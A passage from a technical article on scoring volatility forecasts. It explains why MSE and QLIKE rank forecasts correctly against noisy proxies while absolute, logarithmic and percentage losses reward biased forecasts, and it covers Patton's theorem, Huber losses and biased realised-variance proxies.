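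The weight on 2008 mostly did not produce a wrong ranking one day ahead. Both MSE and QLIKE put EGARCH first and the 60-day average last, and the appendix says that the choice of loss did not change the rankings over the full period, although the evidence from MSE was more mixed. At longer horizons within the crisis, the two scores ranked the models differently. Three weeks ahead, the 60-day average, the crudest of the three methods, had the best MSE, at 151 against 158 for TARCH and 166 for GARCH. But it had the worst QLIKE, at 1.170 against 0.672 for TARCH and 0.798 for GARCH. The authors wrote that MSE gave a "much more confused picture" of that autumn. The reversal shows that the eight years of data had little to do with the MSE result. It does not by itself prove that MSE was wrong, because QLIKE also penalizes low forecasts more severely, and a 60-day average is slow to rise.

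The same distortion appears when researchers average losses across assets. In the appendix, TARCH's one-day MSE against squared returns averages 4.0 for exchange rates and 73.6 for international stock indices, while its QLIKE averages 1.98 and 2.25. Currencies are somewhat easier to forecast, but most of the eighteenfold gap in MSE arises because they move less. A single MSE averaged across both groups therefore mainly measures forecast performance on stock indices.

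### Do spikes deserve their weight?

One serious objection is that none of this is a distortion. People set margins and pay for volatility forecasts largely because of days like those in October 2008. A forecaster who is perfect on 99 calm days and then far too low on the hundredth may be worse than useless. On this view, the spike should dominate the score, and B deserved to win.

As the objection says, a spike day should count for more than a calm day in many uses. How much more depends on what the user loses from forecast errors, and squared error on the variance scale may give the spike too much weight. Consider a risk manager who holds a buffer equal to the loss that normally distributed returns should exceed on one day in a hundred, which is about 2.33 times the forecast volatility. On the spike day, the correct buffer is 11.6% of the position. A's forecast gives 7.0% and B's gives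 8.1%. On calm days, the correct buffer is 2.3%. A's forecast gives that amount, while B's gives 2.8%, which is more than needed.

Using B therefore adds 1.1 percentage points of protection on one day and 0.5 points of unnecessary buffer on each of the other 99. If costs are proportional, B is the better choice only when a point of missing buffer costs at least 48 times as much as a point of idle buffer for a day. A clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade and has to pay if one side fails, might well accept that ratio, but a fund with cheap access to cash might not. B has the lower MSE in both cases, because the weights come from squaring the errors and don't depend on either user's costs.

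The other reply is that one spike is only one observation, which matters even to a user who cares only about spikes. B's forecast of 12 may reflect a better model, or B may forecast too high in general, as its calm-day forecasts suggest. A single extreme day can't distinguish these explanations, even when it gets most of the weight.

The RiskMetrics and rolling-window forecasts from the earlier example show how this happens even when MSE targets the right quantity. After a 5% move, the RiskMetrics forecast was 2.44 and the 60-day window's was 1.4. If the next day's squared return is 1, the loss difference is (2.44 − 1.4)(3.84 − 2), or 1.9 in favour of the window. If the next day brings another 5% move, the difference is 48 in favour of RiskMetrics, so one repeat cancels 25 quiet days. This weighting is sound in principle. If a second 5% move follows once in 26 times, the expected squared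 return is 1.92, halfway between the two forecasts, and they should tie. But a sample with ten such episodes will usually contain no repeat, and then the window wins easily. If it contains one or two, RiskMetrics wins by a wide margin.

Suppose forecasters A and B are tested on days that each have an independent 1% chance of a spike. About 37% of hundred-day samples contain no spike, and A wins all of these with a perfect score. B wins the rest. Neither forecaster changes between samples, so the winner depends only on whether the test period includes a spike. Volatility clustering makes this problem worse in real markets. The eighty or so trading days of autumn 2008 belonged to one crisis, so they were not eighty independent tests of a model. This is also why heavy tails weaken the significance tests that researchers apply to MSE differences.

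A longer sample makes the comparison more reliable, but only slowly, because it must include more separate volatility spikes. It doesn't change the heavy weight that mean-squared error gives to errors during those spikes, and a user may or may not want that weighting.

Dropping the days with the most extreme returns biases an MSE comparison toward forecasts that are too low. If the true variance is always 1, returns are normal, and a researcher discards the 5% of days with the largest squared returns, the remaining squared returns average only 0.76. The forecast with the lowest MSE on those days is then 24% below the true variance. Squared returns match the true variance on average only when the largest ones are included, so any score that reduces their influence has to correct for the resulting bias.

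## Why not use absolute, logarithmic or percentage errors instead?

If dropping the extreme days biases the score, a gentler alternative is to keep every day and change the penalty. Many researchers have done this since the early 1990s, some by using absolute errors, which grow in proportion to the miss instead of its square. Others took square roots or logarithms before squaring, or divided each error by the forecast. All of these reduce the weight of a spike. In the example of a hundred days with one spike, MSE ranked forecaster B first, but all of these measures rank forecaster A, who was exactly right on 99 days, first.

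That example had a perfect proxy. When the proxy is noisy, the forecast that scores best on average under each of these losses differs from the true variance. Patton worked out this forecast for seven losses that volatility researchers had been using.

### The forecast that each loss rewards

The proxy here is the squared daily return, r² = σ²ε², where ε is the return divided by its true volatility, σ.

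Absolute error, |r² − h|, is lowest on average when the forecast h is the median of r², as in the earlier two-forecaster example. Raising h by a small amount δ adds δ to the loss on days when r² is below h and subtracts δ on days when r² is above h, so the expected loss is lowest when r² is equally likely to fall on either side. For normal returns the median is about 0.45σ², so a forecaster who knows that the variance is 1 gets the best score by reporting 0.45. Taking square roots or logarithms doesn't change which day is in the middle, so absolute error on the volatility or log scale has the same best forecast.

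Squared error on the volatility scale, (|r| − √h)², rewards the mean of the absolute return:

√h* = E|r|, so h* = (E|r|)² = σ²(E|ε|)²

For normal returns (E|ε|)² is 2/π, or 0.64. Since the variance of |r| equals E[r²] − (E|r|)², the same result can be written as

h* = σ² − Var(|r|)

The best forecast is too low by exactly the variance of the absolute return, so any noise at all pulls it down.

Squared percentage error is (r²/h − 1)². With κ for the kurtosis of the return, its expected value is

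E[(r²/h − 1)²] = κσ⁴/h² − 2σ²/h + 1

The expected loss is quadratic in 1/h and is lowest at h* = κσ². For normal returns κ = 3, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is three times the true variance. Its expected loss is 0.67, compared with 2 for the correct forecast. Even a forecast of a million times the true variance has a lower expected loss than the correct one, at about 1.

Squared error on the log scale is lowest when log h equals the mean of log r². For normal returns, that mean is 1.27 below the log of the true variance, so the loss favors a forecast of only e^(−1.27), or 0.28, times the true variance. Very quiet days cause this bias. If volatility is 1% and the price moves by 0.01%, the correct forecast gets a squared log error of 85, against 10 for a 5% move. The most extreme errors thus come from the smallest returns instead of the largest, and the loss is undefined on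 a day when the price does not change.

The last loss is absolute percentage error, |r²/h − 1|. Its best forecast is the h at which squared returns below h add up to as much as those above it. This h is high because a few large returns make up much of the total. With normal returns, the price moves more than about 1.54 standard deviations on one day in eight, and those days account for half the total, so the best forecast is 2.36 times the variance.

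The table below gives Patton's results as multiples of the true variance. The columns for the range and realised variance assume his simple case, a day with constant volatility and no jumps. The row for absolute error covers three of his seven loss functions. Every entry would be 1 for MSE and QLIKE.

| Loss | Squared return, normal | Squared return, Student's t (6 degrees of freedom) | High–low range | Half-hour RV | Five-minute RV |
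|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on logs | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Squared error on volatilities | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Absolute error on variances, volatilities or logs | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Absolute percentage error | 2.36 | 2.73 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Squared percentage error | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

Fat tails make every bias worse, especially that of squared percentage error, which depends directly on the kurtosis. If returns follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the forecast that minimizes expected squared percentage error is nine times the variance. With four or fewer degrees of freedom, no finite forecast minimizes it.

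Some losses favor low forecasts and others high ones because the effect of noise in the proxy can depend on the forecast. Noise raises the expected loss by roughly half the proxy's variance times the curvature of the loss, meaning its second derivative with respect to σ̂². For MSE the curvature is always 2, so the increase is the same for every forecast. For squared percentage error the curvature is 2/h², so a higher forecast reduces the increase. For squared error on volatilities it is √h/(2σ̂³), so a lower forecast does. Patton proves that, for smooth losses, the direction of the bias depends on whether the curvature rises or falls with the forecast. A more general theorem identifies all the losses that have no bias.

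### Dividing by the outcome

Outside volatility research, "percentage error" usually means the error divided by the outcome, not by the forecast. The M-competitions, a series of forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, made this measure familiar. Later rounds used a "symmetric" version that divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

Ordinary absolute percentage error works badly with squared returns, because dividing by a squared return near zero produces an enormous number. If returns are normal, the expected loss is infinite for every positive forecast. Realised variance avoids this problem, but days when it happens to fall below the true variance still get extra weight, which biases the best forecast downward. In Patton's simple model of a trading day, the best forecast is 0.80 times the true variance when realised variance is computed from half-hour returns,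 and 0.97 times when it is computed from five-minute returns. Symmetric absolute percentage error cannot exceed 200%, so the expected loss is finite even with squared returns, but the best forecast is then only about 0.7 times the true variance.

Hansen and Lunde (2001), in *A Comparison of Volatility Models*, thought it awkward to measure an error relative to the forecast, and recommended dividing by an intraday measure of variance where one exists. For squared percentage error on the simple day, this changes the best forecast from (1 + 2/m) times the variance to (1 − 4/m) times, where m is the number of intraday returns. With five-minute data, the multiple falls from 1.03 to 0.95. Their version may be easier to interpret, but its bias is larger and is downward instead of upward.

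### When good intraday data are not enough

Judging by the last column of the table, five-minute data almost solve the problem. Patton and Sheppard checked this under less convenient assumptions by simulating prices every second, or 23,400 steps per trading day. In two of their models, volatility changes randomly but slowly, and the biases barely differ from those on the simple day.

The third model has two volatility factors. One is very persistent, and the other loses half of any disturbance in about half a day. Together they produce sudden bursts that resemble price jumps. The best forecasts, again as multiples of the true expected variance, were as follows.

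| Loss, two-factor model | Squared return | High–low range | Half-hour RV | Five-minute RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on logs | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Squared error on volatilities | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Absolute error on any of the three scales | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Absolute percentage error | 6.60 | 3.47 | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| Squared percentage error | 20.60 | 9.79 | 9.03 | 6.70 |

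Even with five-minute data, the best forecast ranges from 0.35 to 6.70 times the true value, a wider range of bias than squared returns produce when returns are normally distributed.

More frequent data cannot remove this bias because much of it does not come from measurement error. On the simple day, the variance is fixed in advance, and realised variance differs from it only because the sample of returns is finite. In the two-factor model, however, the variance that accumulates over the day is hard to predict the evening before. Five-minute returns measure that variance more precisely, but it still varies widely and unevenly around its expected value, which affects these losses just as noise does.

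We can estimate roughly how the bias depends on this unpredictability by assuming that the logarithm of realised variance, given what is known in advance, is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best forecasts are then the following multiples of the expected variance.

| Loss | Multiple | s² = 0.47 | s² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, or squared error on logs | e^(−s²/2) | 0.79 | 0.37 |
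| Squared error on volatilities | e^(−s²/4) | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Absolute percentage error | e^(s²/2) | 1.26 | 2.72 |
| Squared percentage error | e^(s²) | 1.60 | 7.39 |

The last column is close to the simulated results for five-minute data, so the two-factor model behaves roughly as if s² were 2. In real markets, s² is probably lower. Under the same assumption, a correct variance forecast has an expected QLIKE of s²/2. The best one-day model in Brownlees, Engle and Kelly's study of the S&P 500 had a QLIKE of 0.234 against realised variance, which would imply an s² of 0.47. Some of that loss must have come from avoidable errors in the model, so the column for 0.47 probably overstates the bias. Still, the bias for a large stock index could plausibly be 10% or 20%, well above the 1% to 3% on the simple day.

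### Why studies of the same models disagreed

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers often scored volatility models by several losses and found that the best model changed with the loss. The same thing happens in a simple example where the true variance is always 1, returns are normal, and three forecasters always predict 0.5, 1 and 3, respectively. The table gives their expected losses against squared returns, with the lowest in each row in bold.

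| Loss | h = 0.5 | h = 1 (correct) | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2.25 | **2.00** | 6.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.58 | **1.27** | 1.70 |
| Absolute error | **0.86** | 0.97 | 2.28 |
| Squared error on volatilities | **0.37** | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Squared error on logs | **5.27** | 6.55 | 10.55 |
| Absolute percentage error | 1.72 | 0.97 | **0.76** |
| Squared percentage error | 9.00 | 2.00 | **0.67** |

A study that reported all seven losses would find three different winners, and a longer sample would only make each result more certain. Patton offers this as an explanation for the conflicting rankings. If one loss is lowest for forecasts below half the variance and another is lowest for forecasts of at least three times the variance, the two will rank different models first.

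Hansen and Lunde used seven losses to compare 330 models from the ARCH family on about a year of data each for the mark–dollar exchange rate and IBM shares. On the IBM data, the model with the lowest squared percentage error was in the bottom tenth by absolute error. Integrated GARCH, a version of GARCH in which shocks to variance never fade from the forecast, did poorly by every loss except squared percentage error. Hansen and Lunde suggested that it sometimes predicted far too much volatility, which squared percentage error penalizes only lightly because the loss from a forecast that is too high can't exceed 1 on any day. By absolute error, about a quarter of the models did worse on the IBM data than ARCH(1), which uses only the previous day's return and was among the worst models by most other losses.

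However, Patton's figures for the simple day can't fully explain these results. Hansen and Lunde scored their models against intraday measures, mostly built from five-minute returns, for which his table gives multiples of 0.99 and 1.03. A bias that small seems unlikely to move a model from first place to the bottom tenth. The unpredictability of each day's variance is a more plausible explanation, since it could make one of the two best forecasts twice the other even with a good proxy. Many of the 330 models were also similar, so small differences in the average level of their forecasts could have moved them many places in the ranking.

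Even unbiased losses can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, because one loss may give more weight to calm days than another. MSE and QLIKE sometimes disagree for this reason.

### Huber losses

A compromise is to square small errors but not large ones. The statistician Peter Huber proposed such a loss in 1964. With a cut-off τ, it is

½(σ̂² − h)² if |σ̂² − h| is at most τ
τ|σ̂² − h| − ½τ² otherwise

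Ordinary days then count as they do in MSE, while the penalty for a spike grows only in proportion to the error. This makes the score less sensitive to outliers than MSE, though the penalty still has no upper limit.

*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) calls the best forecast under the Huber loss the Huber mean, and describes it as an intermediary between the median and the mean. The loss is "strictly consistent" for the Huber mean, in the terminology of *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023), meaning that only the Huber mean minimizes the expected loss. For a skewed proxy such as the squared return, the Huber mean is below the true variance.

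The cut-off τ determines how far the best forecast falls below the true variance. If the variance is 1 and returns are normal, the best forecast is 0.69 with τ = 1, 0.92 with τ = 3, and 0.998 with τ = 10. A researcher might accept an 8% bias and choose τ = 3. But a fixed cut-off becomes much tighter relative to the data when volatility rises. If the true variance jumps to 25 and τ stays at 3, nearly every error is on the straight part of the loss, and the best forecast is about 11.5, less than half the true variance. The loss would then favour models that react too little to a spike in volatility.

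Making the cut-off rise with volatility would keep the proportional bias steady, but it would require an estimate of current volatility, which can't be observed. A better proxy helps more directly. Five-minute realised variance is nearly symmetric on Patton's simple day, so its mean and median almost coincide and the Huber mean is close to both.

### Truncating the proxy instead

Another remedy is to change the proxy instead of the loss. Wang, An and Zhu (2021), in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, score forecasts by MSE and QLIKE but limit how much the largest squared returns affect the proxy. Their simplest version caps r² at a level c.

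Clipping a large return in this way causes less bias than discarding the day. Suppose the variance is 1, returns are normal, and squared returns are capped at 3.84, a level they exceed on one day in twenty. The clipped proxy averages 0.91, whereas discarding those days gave an average of 0.76. But a forecast equal to the proxy's mean gets the best expected score under both MSE and QLIKE, so the best-scoring forecast is still 9% too low.

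The argument for accepting some bias is that Patton's definition concerns expected losses, while a researcher has only an average over T days. One huge return can push that average far from its expected value and put the wrong forecast first. Clipping the proxy makes the average steadier but adds bias, and Wang and colleagues choose the ceiling, c, to balance bias against sampling error. The bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/c and the sampling error shrinks like 1/√T, so they let c grow in proportion to √T, and in a very long sample the proxy is hardly clipped.

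Wang and colleagues prefer a more elaborate proxy, a weighted Huber estimate computed from the squared returns of the day itself and the days after it, with exponentially declining weights and a cut-off set from the data. They prove that large errors in the resulting comparison are very unlikely if returns have a finite fourth moment and volatility changes slowly. An ordinary average of such heavy-tailed data has no equally strong guarantee.

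They applied the method to daily Bitcoin returns from 2019 and 2020, which included a one-day fall of more than 20% in March 2020. They compared an exponentially weighted average of past squared returns with a Huber version of the same forecast. Over the full 691 days, the Huber forecast had the lower MSE and the ordinary average had the lower QLIKE, whether the proxy was ordinary or Huber. In rolling windows of 180 days, the MSE ranking reversed for a long stretch with the ordinary proxy, but for a much shorter one with the Huber proxy.

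A steadier ranking is useful but may still be wrong. Nobody knows Bitcoin's true variance, and the Huber proxy makes the ranking steadier by reducing the influence of March 2020. It may also favour a forecast that truncates returns in a similar way, a danger that Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they warn against choosing the truncation level subjectively. The Huber proxy was also noticeably lower than the ordinary one. Over the full sample, its ratio to the ordinary 14-day forecast averaged 1.29, compared with 1.67 for the ordinary proxy, a drop of 23%.

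The theory also treats the path of volatility as given in advance, which is a significant gap because it excludes GARCH and any other model in which today's return affects tomorrow's variance. Including later days in the proxy creates a further bias whenever volatility returns to normal quickly. The days after a spike are usually calmer, so they pull the proxy below the variance on the day of the spike, even without clipping.

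### When these losses are the right choice

These losses can still suit a user who wants to forecast the median, or some other target, instead of the variance. Patton gives the examples of an investor's utility from a portfolio and the profits of an option-trading strategy. Both are sensible ways to judge a volatility forecast, but the true variance is not generally the best forecast under either. Likewise, someone who cares about proportional errors in both calm and turbulent markets may reasonably want to forecast log volatility and score it on that scale. It is a mistake, however, to describe the winner under such a loss as the best forecast of variance.

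The forecasts should also estimate the statistic that the loss favours. A HAR model fitted to log realised variance predicts the mean of the logarithm. Exponentiating that prediction gives approximately the median variance, which is below the mean. Absolute error favours leaving the forecast at the median, while MSE favours raising it to the mean. Comparing this model with a GARCH variance forecast by absolute error would therefore give the HAR model an advantage unrelated to how well it follows changes in volatility.

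Squared returns can cause trouble even when the loss function suits the user's target. If the target is log σ², the proxy log r² is too low by 1.27 on average when returns are normal. Adding 1.27 every day fixes this, but the correction is 1.50 if returns follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom. A user who wants σ has to multiply the absolute return by 1.25 if returns are normal and by 1.33 if they follow that t distribution. These corrections depend on the whole distribution of returns, whereas MSE and QLIKE need only a proxy that is right on average.

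Good intraday data make the choice of loss less risky, particularly when the competing forecasts have similar average levels. A loss that favours forecasts 2% too low is unlikely to reverse the ranking of two models that have the same average forecast but react very differently to news. To check whether forecast levels are affecting a ranking, one can multiply each forecast by the constant that minimises its average loss and compare the models again. When Wang and colleagues did this for their 14-day Bitcoin forecasts, the Huber version won under both MSE and QLIKE, so most of the earlier disagreement had come from the level of the forecasts. However, rescaling uses information from the test period and removes the penalty for a model whose level really was wrong.

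## Which losses rank forecasts correctly when true volatility is never observed?

Of the nine losses that Patton compared, only MSE and QLIKE give the true variance the lowest expected loss whichever proxy is used. Many losses outside those nine do the same, and econometricians arrived at a simple description of the whole class in two steps.

Hansen and Lunde (2006) showed in *Consistent ranking of volatility models* that scoring ARCH-type models against squared returns can make an inferior model look best, with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. Suppose the true variance is always 1, returns are normal, and one forecaster always predicts 1 while another always predicts 0.5. After 100 days, absolute error ranks the wrong forecaster first with a probability of about 99%, while MSE ranks the right one first with a probability of about 97%. After 250 days, both probabilities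 are above 99.8%.

Hansen and Lunde also found a condition that rules this out. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the proxy, ∂²L/∂(σ̂²)², must not depend on the forecast h. Integrating twice shows what such a loss looks like:

L(σ̂², h) = G(σ̂²) + p(h) + q(h)σ̂²

The first term is the same for every forecast, so the loss difference between two forecasts is

p(h₁) − p(h₂) + [q(h₁) − q(h₂)]σ̂²

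which is linear in the proxy. Both forecasts depend only on past information, so averaging over the possible outcomes just replaces σ̂² with its expected value. If the proxy is conditionally unbiased, that value is σ², and the expected loss difference is exactly what it would have been with the true variance. MSE passes because its second derivative is constant, and so does QLIKE, whose second derivative is 1/σ̂⁴.

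Nour Meddahi showed in 2001 that the R² of a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, though not an average of daily losses, also ranks forecasts in the same order with an unbiased proxy as with true volatility. R² is the squared covariance of proxy and forecast, divided by the product of their variances. Unbiased noise doesn't change the covariance, and it raises the proxy's variance by the same amount for every forecast. Hansen and Lunde showed that the R² from regressing the log of the proxy on the log of the forecast lacks this property.

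### Patton's theorem

Hansen and Lunde's condition is sufficient, which leaves open whether other losses also work. Patton, whose paper reached the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011, settled this for smooth losses that are lowest when the forecast equals the outcome. In symbols, a loss is proxy-robust if, for any two forecasts and every conditionally unbiased proxy,

E[L(σ², h₁)] ≤ E[L(σ², h₂)] exactly when E[L(σ̂², h₁)] ≤ E[L(σ̂², h₂)]

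Patton proved that a loss has this property if and only if it takes the form

L(σ̂², h) = C̃(h) + B(σ̂²) + C(h)(σ̂² − h)

where C is a smooth function that falls as h rises, C̃ is a function whose derivative is C, and B is any smooth function of the proxy alone. MSE has C(h) = −2h, and QLIKE has C(h) = 1/h.

The formula is easier to understand from its slope, the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast rises:

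∂L/∂h = C′(h)(σ̂² − h)

The slope of the loss with respect to the forecast is the forecast error multiplied by a weight, C′, which can depend on the forecast but not on the outcome. Since C′ is negative, raising a forecast that is too low reduces the loss.

Patton proves that three statements are equivalent by showing that each implies the next and the last implies the first: the loss has this form, the loss is proxy-robust, and the true variance is the best forecast under the loss. A loss of this form is linear in the proxy apart from B, so Hansen and Lunde's argument makes it proxy-robust. If a loss is proxy-robust, it ranks forecasts in the same order against a noisy proxy as against the true variance σ². No forecast can beat σ² when scored against the true variance, so σ² must also have the lowest expected loss against the proxy.

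The remaining step, from the best forecast back to the formula, is the hard one. Patton proves it for continuous distributions with a generalised version of Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, but a proxy with only two possible values gives the idea. Let the proxy be x with probability p and y otherwise, with x above its mean m and y below. Write s(x) and s(y) for the slope of the loss at h = m after each outcome. The best forecast is m, so the expected slope there is zero:

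p s(x) + (1 − p) s(y) = 0

The definition of the mean gives

p(x − m) + (1 − p)(y − m) = 0

Together these imply that s(x)/(x − m) = s(y)/(y − m). This holds for every x above m and every y below it, so the ratio is the same for every outcome and depends only on m, which is also the forecast h. The slope must therefore be (σ̂² − h) multiplied by some function of h, and integrating it gives Patton's formula.

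The slope also shows why the alternatives failed. Under absolute error, it is always 1 or −1, regardless of the size of the forecast error. Under squared error on volatilities, it is proportional to σ̂ − √h, the difference between two volatilities rather than two variances.

*On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) proves that the losses that preserve the order of two forecasts are the same ones that preserve the gap between their expected losses, although preserving the order might seem a weaker demand. More losses qualify when the range of possible proxy distributions is narrower. For instance, if every proxy were symmetric around the true variance, absolute error would also have the true variance as its best forecast, but squared returns are far from symmetric.

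### A family with one parameter

Patton's class is infinite, since any decreasing C gives a member. He narrowed it by asking for homogeneity, which means that multiplying the proxy and the forecast by a constant a multiplies the loss by a fixed power of a. Exactly one family of proxy-robust losses has this property, and a single number b distinguishes its members:

L(σ̂², h) = (σ̂^(2b+4) − h^(b+2)) / [(b+1)(b+2)] − h^(b+1)(σ̂² − h) / (b+1)

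This formula would divide by zero at two values of b, where the losses are instead

b = −1: h − σ̂² + σ̂² log(σ̂²/h)
b = −2: σ̂²/h − log(σ̂²/h) − 1

The last is QLIKE, and b = 0 gives half the squared error. The slope is much simpler than the losses themselves:

∂L/∂h = −h^b (σ̂² − h)

Every loss in the family uses the same error, σ̂² − h, and b determines only how much weight that error gets at each forecast level. The weight is the same at every level when b = 0, but when b = −2, an error at a forecast of 25 gets 1/625 of the weight of an equal error at a forecast of 1.

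The table compares five members, including the two extremes that Patton used in his tests. The middle columns give the loss for two equal errors in opposite directions when the proxy is 1. The last column gives the factor by which both losses grow if the proxy and the forecast are 25 times as large.

| b | Loss at h = 0.5 | Loss at h = 1.5 | Factor when everything is 25 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
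| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 15,625 |
| 0 (half of MSE) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 625 |
| −1 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 25 |
| −2 (QLIKE) | 0.307 | 0.072 | 1 |
| −5 | 1.417 | 0.034 | 1/15,625 |

Lowering b gives turbulent days less weight, but it also makes the loss penalize low forecasts more than high ones, and a user might prefer to choose these two things separately. When b is below −2, calm days get more weight than turbulent ones at the same proportional error, which few users of volatility forecasts would want.

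Among proxy-robust losses, MSE is the only one that depends solely on the forecast error σ̂² − h, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on the ratio σ̂²/h, apart from constants that don't affect a ranking. If a loss depends only on the error, its slope does too, and the weight C′(h) must be constant, which gives MSE. A loss that depends only on the ratio doesn't change when the proxy and the forecast both double, so its degree of homogeneity is zero. Because that degree is b + 2, b must be −2, which gives QLIKE.

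### A ranking that depends on the units

To show what can happen without homogeneity, Patton uses a proxy-robust loss outside the family, with C′(h) = −log(1 + h). The true variance is always 1. One forecaster always predicts 1/3 and the other always predicts 3/2. Their expected losses, excluding the noise term they share, are as follows.

| | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
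| Original units: variance 1, forecasts 1/3 and 3/2 | 0.0971 | 0.1057 | −0.0087 |
| All values doubled: variance 2, forecasts 2/3 and 3 | 0.6547 | 0.6486 | +0.0061 |

The lower forecast ranks first in the original units but second when every number is doubled, although only the units have changed. The reversal comes from the weight log(1 + h). For small h, the weight is close to h, so the loss behaves like the member with b = 1, which penalizes high forecasts more heavily and ranks 1/3 ahead of 3/2. For larger h, the weight flattens out and the loss moves closer to MSE, which ranks 3/2 first because it is nearer to 1. Doubling the numbers moves both forecasts towards the flatter part of the weight.

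Changing units from percentage returns to decimals divides every variance by 10,000. MSE then falls by a factor of 100 million and QLIKE stays the same, but neither loss ranks the forecasts differently. A researcher who always works in the same units could use a loss that is not homogeneous, such as the sum of MSE and QLIKE, which would still rank the true variance first. But the sum would be almost entirely MSE in some units and almost entirely QLIKE in others, so two researchers using different units could rank the same forecasts differently on the same data.

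### The link to Bregman losses, and forecasts of a whole matrix

Patton's class coincides with the Bregman divergences already mentioned in connection with the split into bias and variance. A Bregman loss starts from a strictly convex function φ, one that curves upwards everywhere, and measures how far φ at the outcome lies above the tangent drawn at the forecast:

φ(σ̂²) − φ(h) − φ′(h)(σ̂² − h)

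Setting φ = −C̃ turns this into Patton's formula, scaled so that a perfect forecast has zero loss. MSE comes from φ(x) = x², QLIKE from −log x, and the member with b = −1 from x log x.

This version gives a short proof that the mean is the best forecast. The expected loss is E[φ(σ̂²)] minus the height, at the proxy's mean m, of the tangent that touches the curve at h. A tangent to a convex function never rises above the function, so its height at m is greatest, and the expected loss smallest, when h = m. The statistician Leonard Savage characterised this class in 1971, long before anyone applied it to volatility, while studying how to reward people for reporting their honest expectation of an uncertain quantity.

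An investor with several assets needs covariances as well as variances, so the forecast becomes a matrix H and the proxy a matrix Σ̂. *On Loss Functions and Ranking Forecasting Performances of Multivariate Volatility Models* (Laurent, Rombouts and Violante, 2009) extends Patton's theorem to this case, and the published version (2013) describes the resulting class of losses as being of the Bregman type. The counterpart of MSE is the squared Frobenius distance, the sum of squared errors over all elements of the matrix. The counterpart of QLIKE for N assets is the Stein loss, tr(H⁻¹Σ̂) − log|H⁻¹Σ̂| − N, where tr is the sum of the diagonal elements and the bars denote a determinant. MSE is no longer unique, because many ways of weighting the errors in different variances and covariances also work. Taking the square root of each day's squared Frobenius distance gives a loss that no longer guarantees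 a correct ranking. The Stein loss also needs an invertible proxy, so a proxy built from one New York trading day of five-minute returns can't be used for more than 78 shares.

Laurent and colleagues tested the theory on 500 simulated histories of two assets, with ten competing models, one of which matched the process that generated the data. Under three proxy-robust losses, the matching model came first in slightly more than half of the histories when forecasts were scored against the true covariance matrix, and that share stayed about the same as the proxy got worse. Under three other losses, the share was stable as long as the proxy came from returns measured over an hour or less. With twelve-hour returns, the share fell from about 50% to 38% for absolute error, from 36% to 22% for a proportional loss, and from 26% to 12% for a logarithmic one. A loss that is not proxy-robust can therefore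 still work if the proxy is accurate enough. The accuracy needed depends on how similar the models are, which a researcher seldom knows in advance.

### When the proxy itself is biased

These results assume that the proxy is conditionally unbiased. If its expected value is kσ² instead of σ², every proxy-robust loss is lowest on average for a forecast of kσ², so switching between these losses doesn't fix the error. The assumption can fail in at least four ways in real markets.

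Price jumps cause trouble mainly when a researcher removes them from the variance measure. Suppose continuous trading contributes a variance of 1 each day, and there is a 5% chance of a 3% jump in either direction. The jump adds 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the conditional variance of the return is 1.45. Ordinary realised variance includes the squared jump, so it also averages 1.45. Measures that filter out jumps would average 1, and the forecast that scored best against them would be 31% too low for anyone exposed to the jumps. Patton notes that when prices jump, the total including squared jumps is the more appropriate measure of risk, and that his results can be similarly extended to cover it.

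Trading noise biases realised variance upwards. Suppose a share has a gap of 0.05% between its buying and selling prices, and each recorded price is equally likely to be either. Every recorded price differs from the midpoint by 0.025%, and each intraday return contains two such errors. With m intraday returns, the expected bias is 2m × 0.025², or about 0.10 squared percentage points for the 78 five-minute returns in a New York trading day. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 1.15 then scores better than the correct forecast under both MSE and QLIKE, however long the sample. Because the bias is a fixed amount, it adds 24% to a calm day's variance of 0.4 but less than half a percent to a variance of 25. It therefore matters more for QLIKE, which weights proportional errors equally on calm and turbulent days. One-second returns would raise the bias to about 29 and make realised variance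 useless as a proxy without a correction.

Share prices also move while the exchange is closed. If a fifth of the close-to-close variance σ² arises overnight, realised variance from trading hours averages 0.8σ². A HAR model fitted to that measure forecasts 0.8σ², while a GARCH model fitted to close-to-close returns forecasts σ². Each model could forecast its own target perfectly, but HAR would score better in any comparison based on trading hours alone.

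Adding the squared overnight return removes this bias but brings back some noise. If σ² = 1 and returns are normal, the combined proxy has a mean-squared error of about 0.10, of which 0.08 comes from the squared overnight return. The squared daily return has a mean-squared error of 2. Multiplying realised variance by 1.25 would be less noisy, but it is right only on average. When a company is due to report earnings after the close, the overnight share of variance is predictably higher, so the scaled proxy is too low on those days.

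The largest failures come from proxies that average over many days. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) tested whether financial news improves volatility forecasts for eleven American shares. Its target came from variance estimates that each cover the latest 252 trading sessions. For a forecast one day ahead, 251 of those sessions are already in the past, so repeating the latest estimate is almost bound to be nearly right. A naive benchmark did have the lowest average QLIKE at horizons of one, five and 22 days. If variance had been 1 for 251 days and then jumped to 25, a plain 252-day average would rise only to 1.10. A model that correctly predicted 25 would then score far worse than one that missed the jump. Lis and colleagues state that their conclusions depend on this long-window target. Their results are useful for forecasting a one-year average, but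 they are weak evidence on whether news helps to predict tomorrow's variance.

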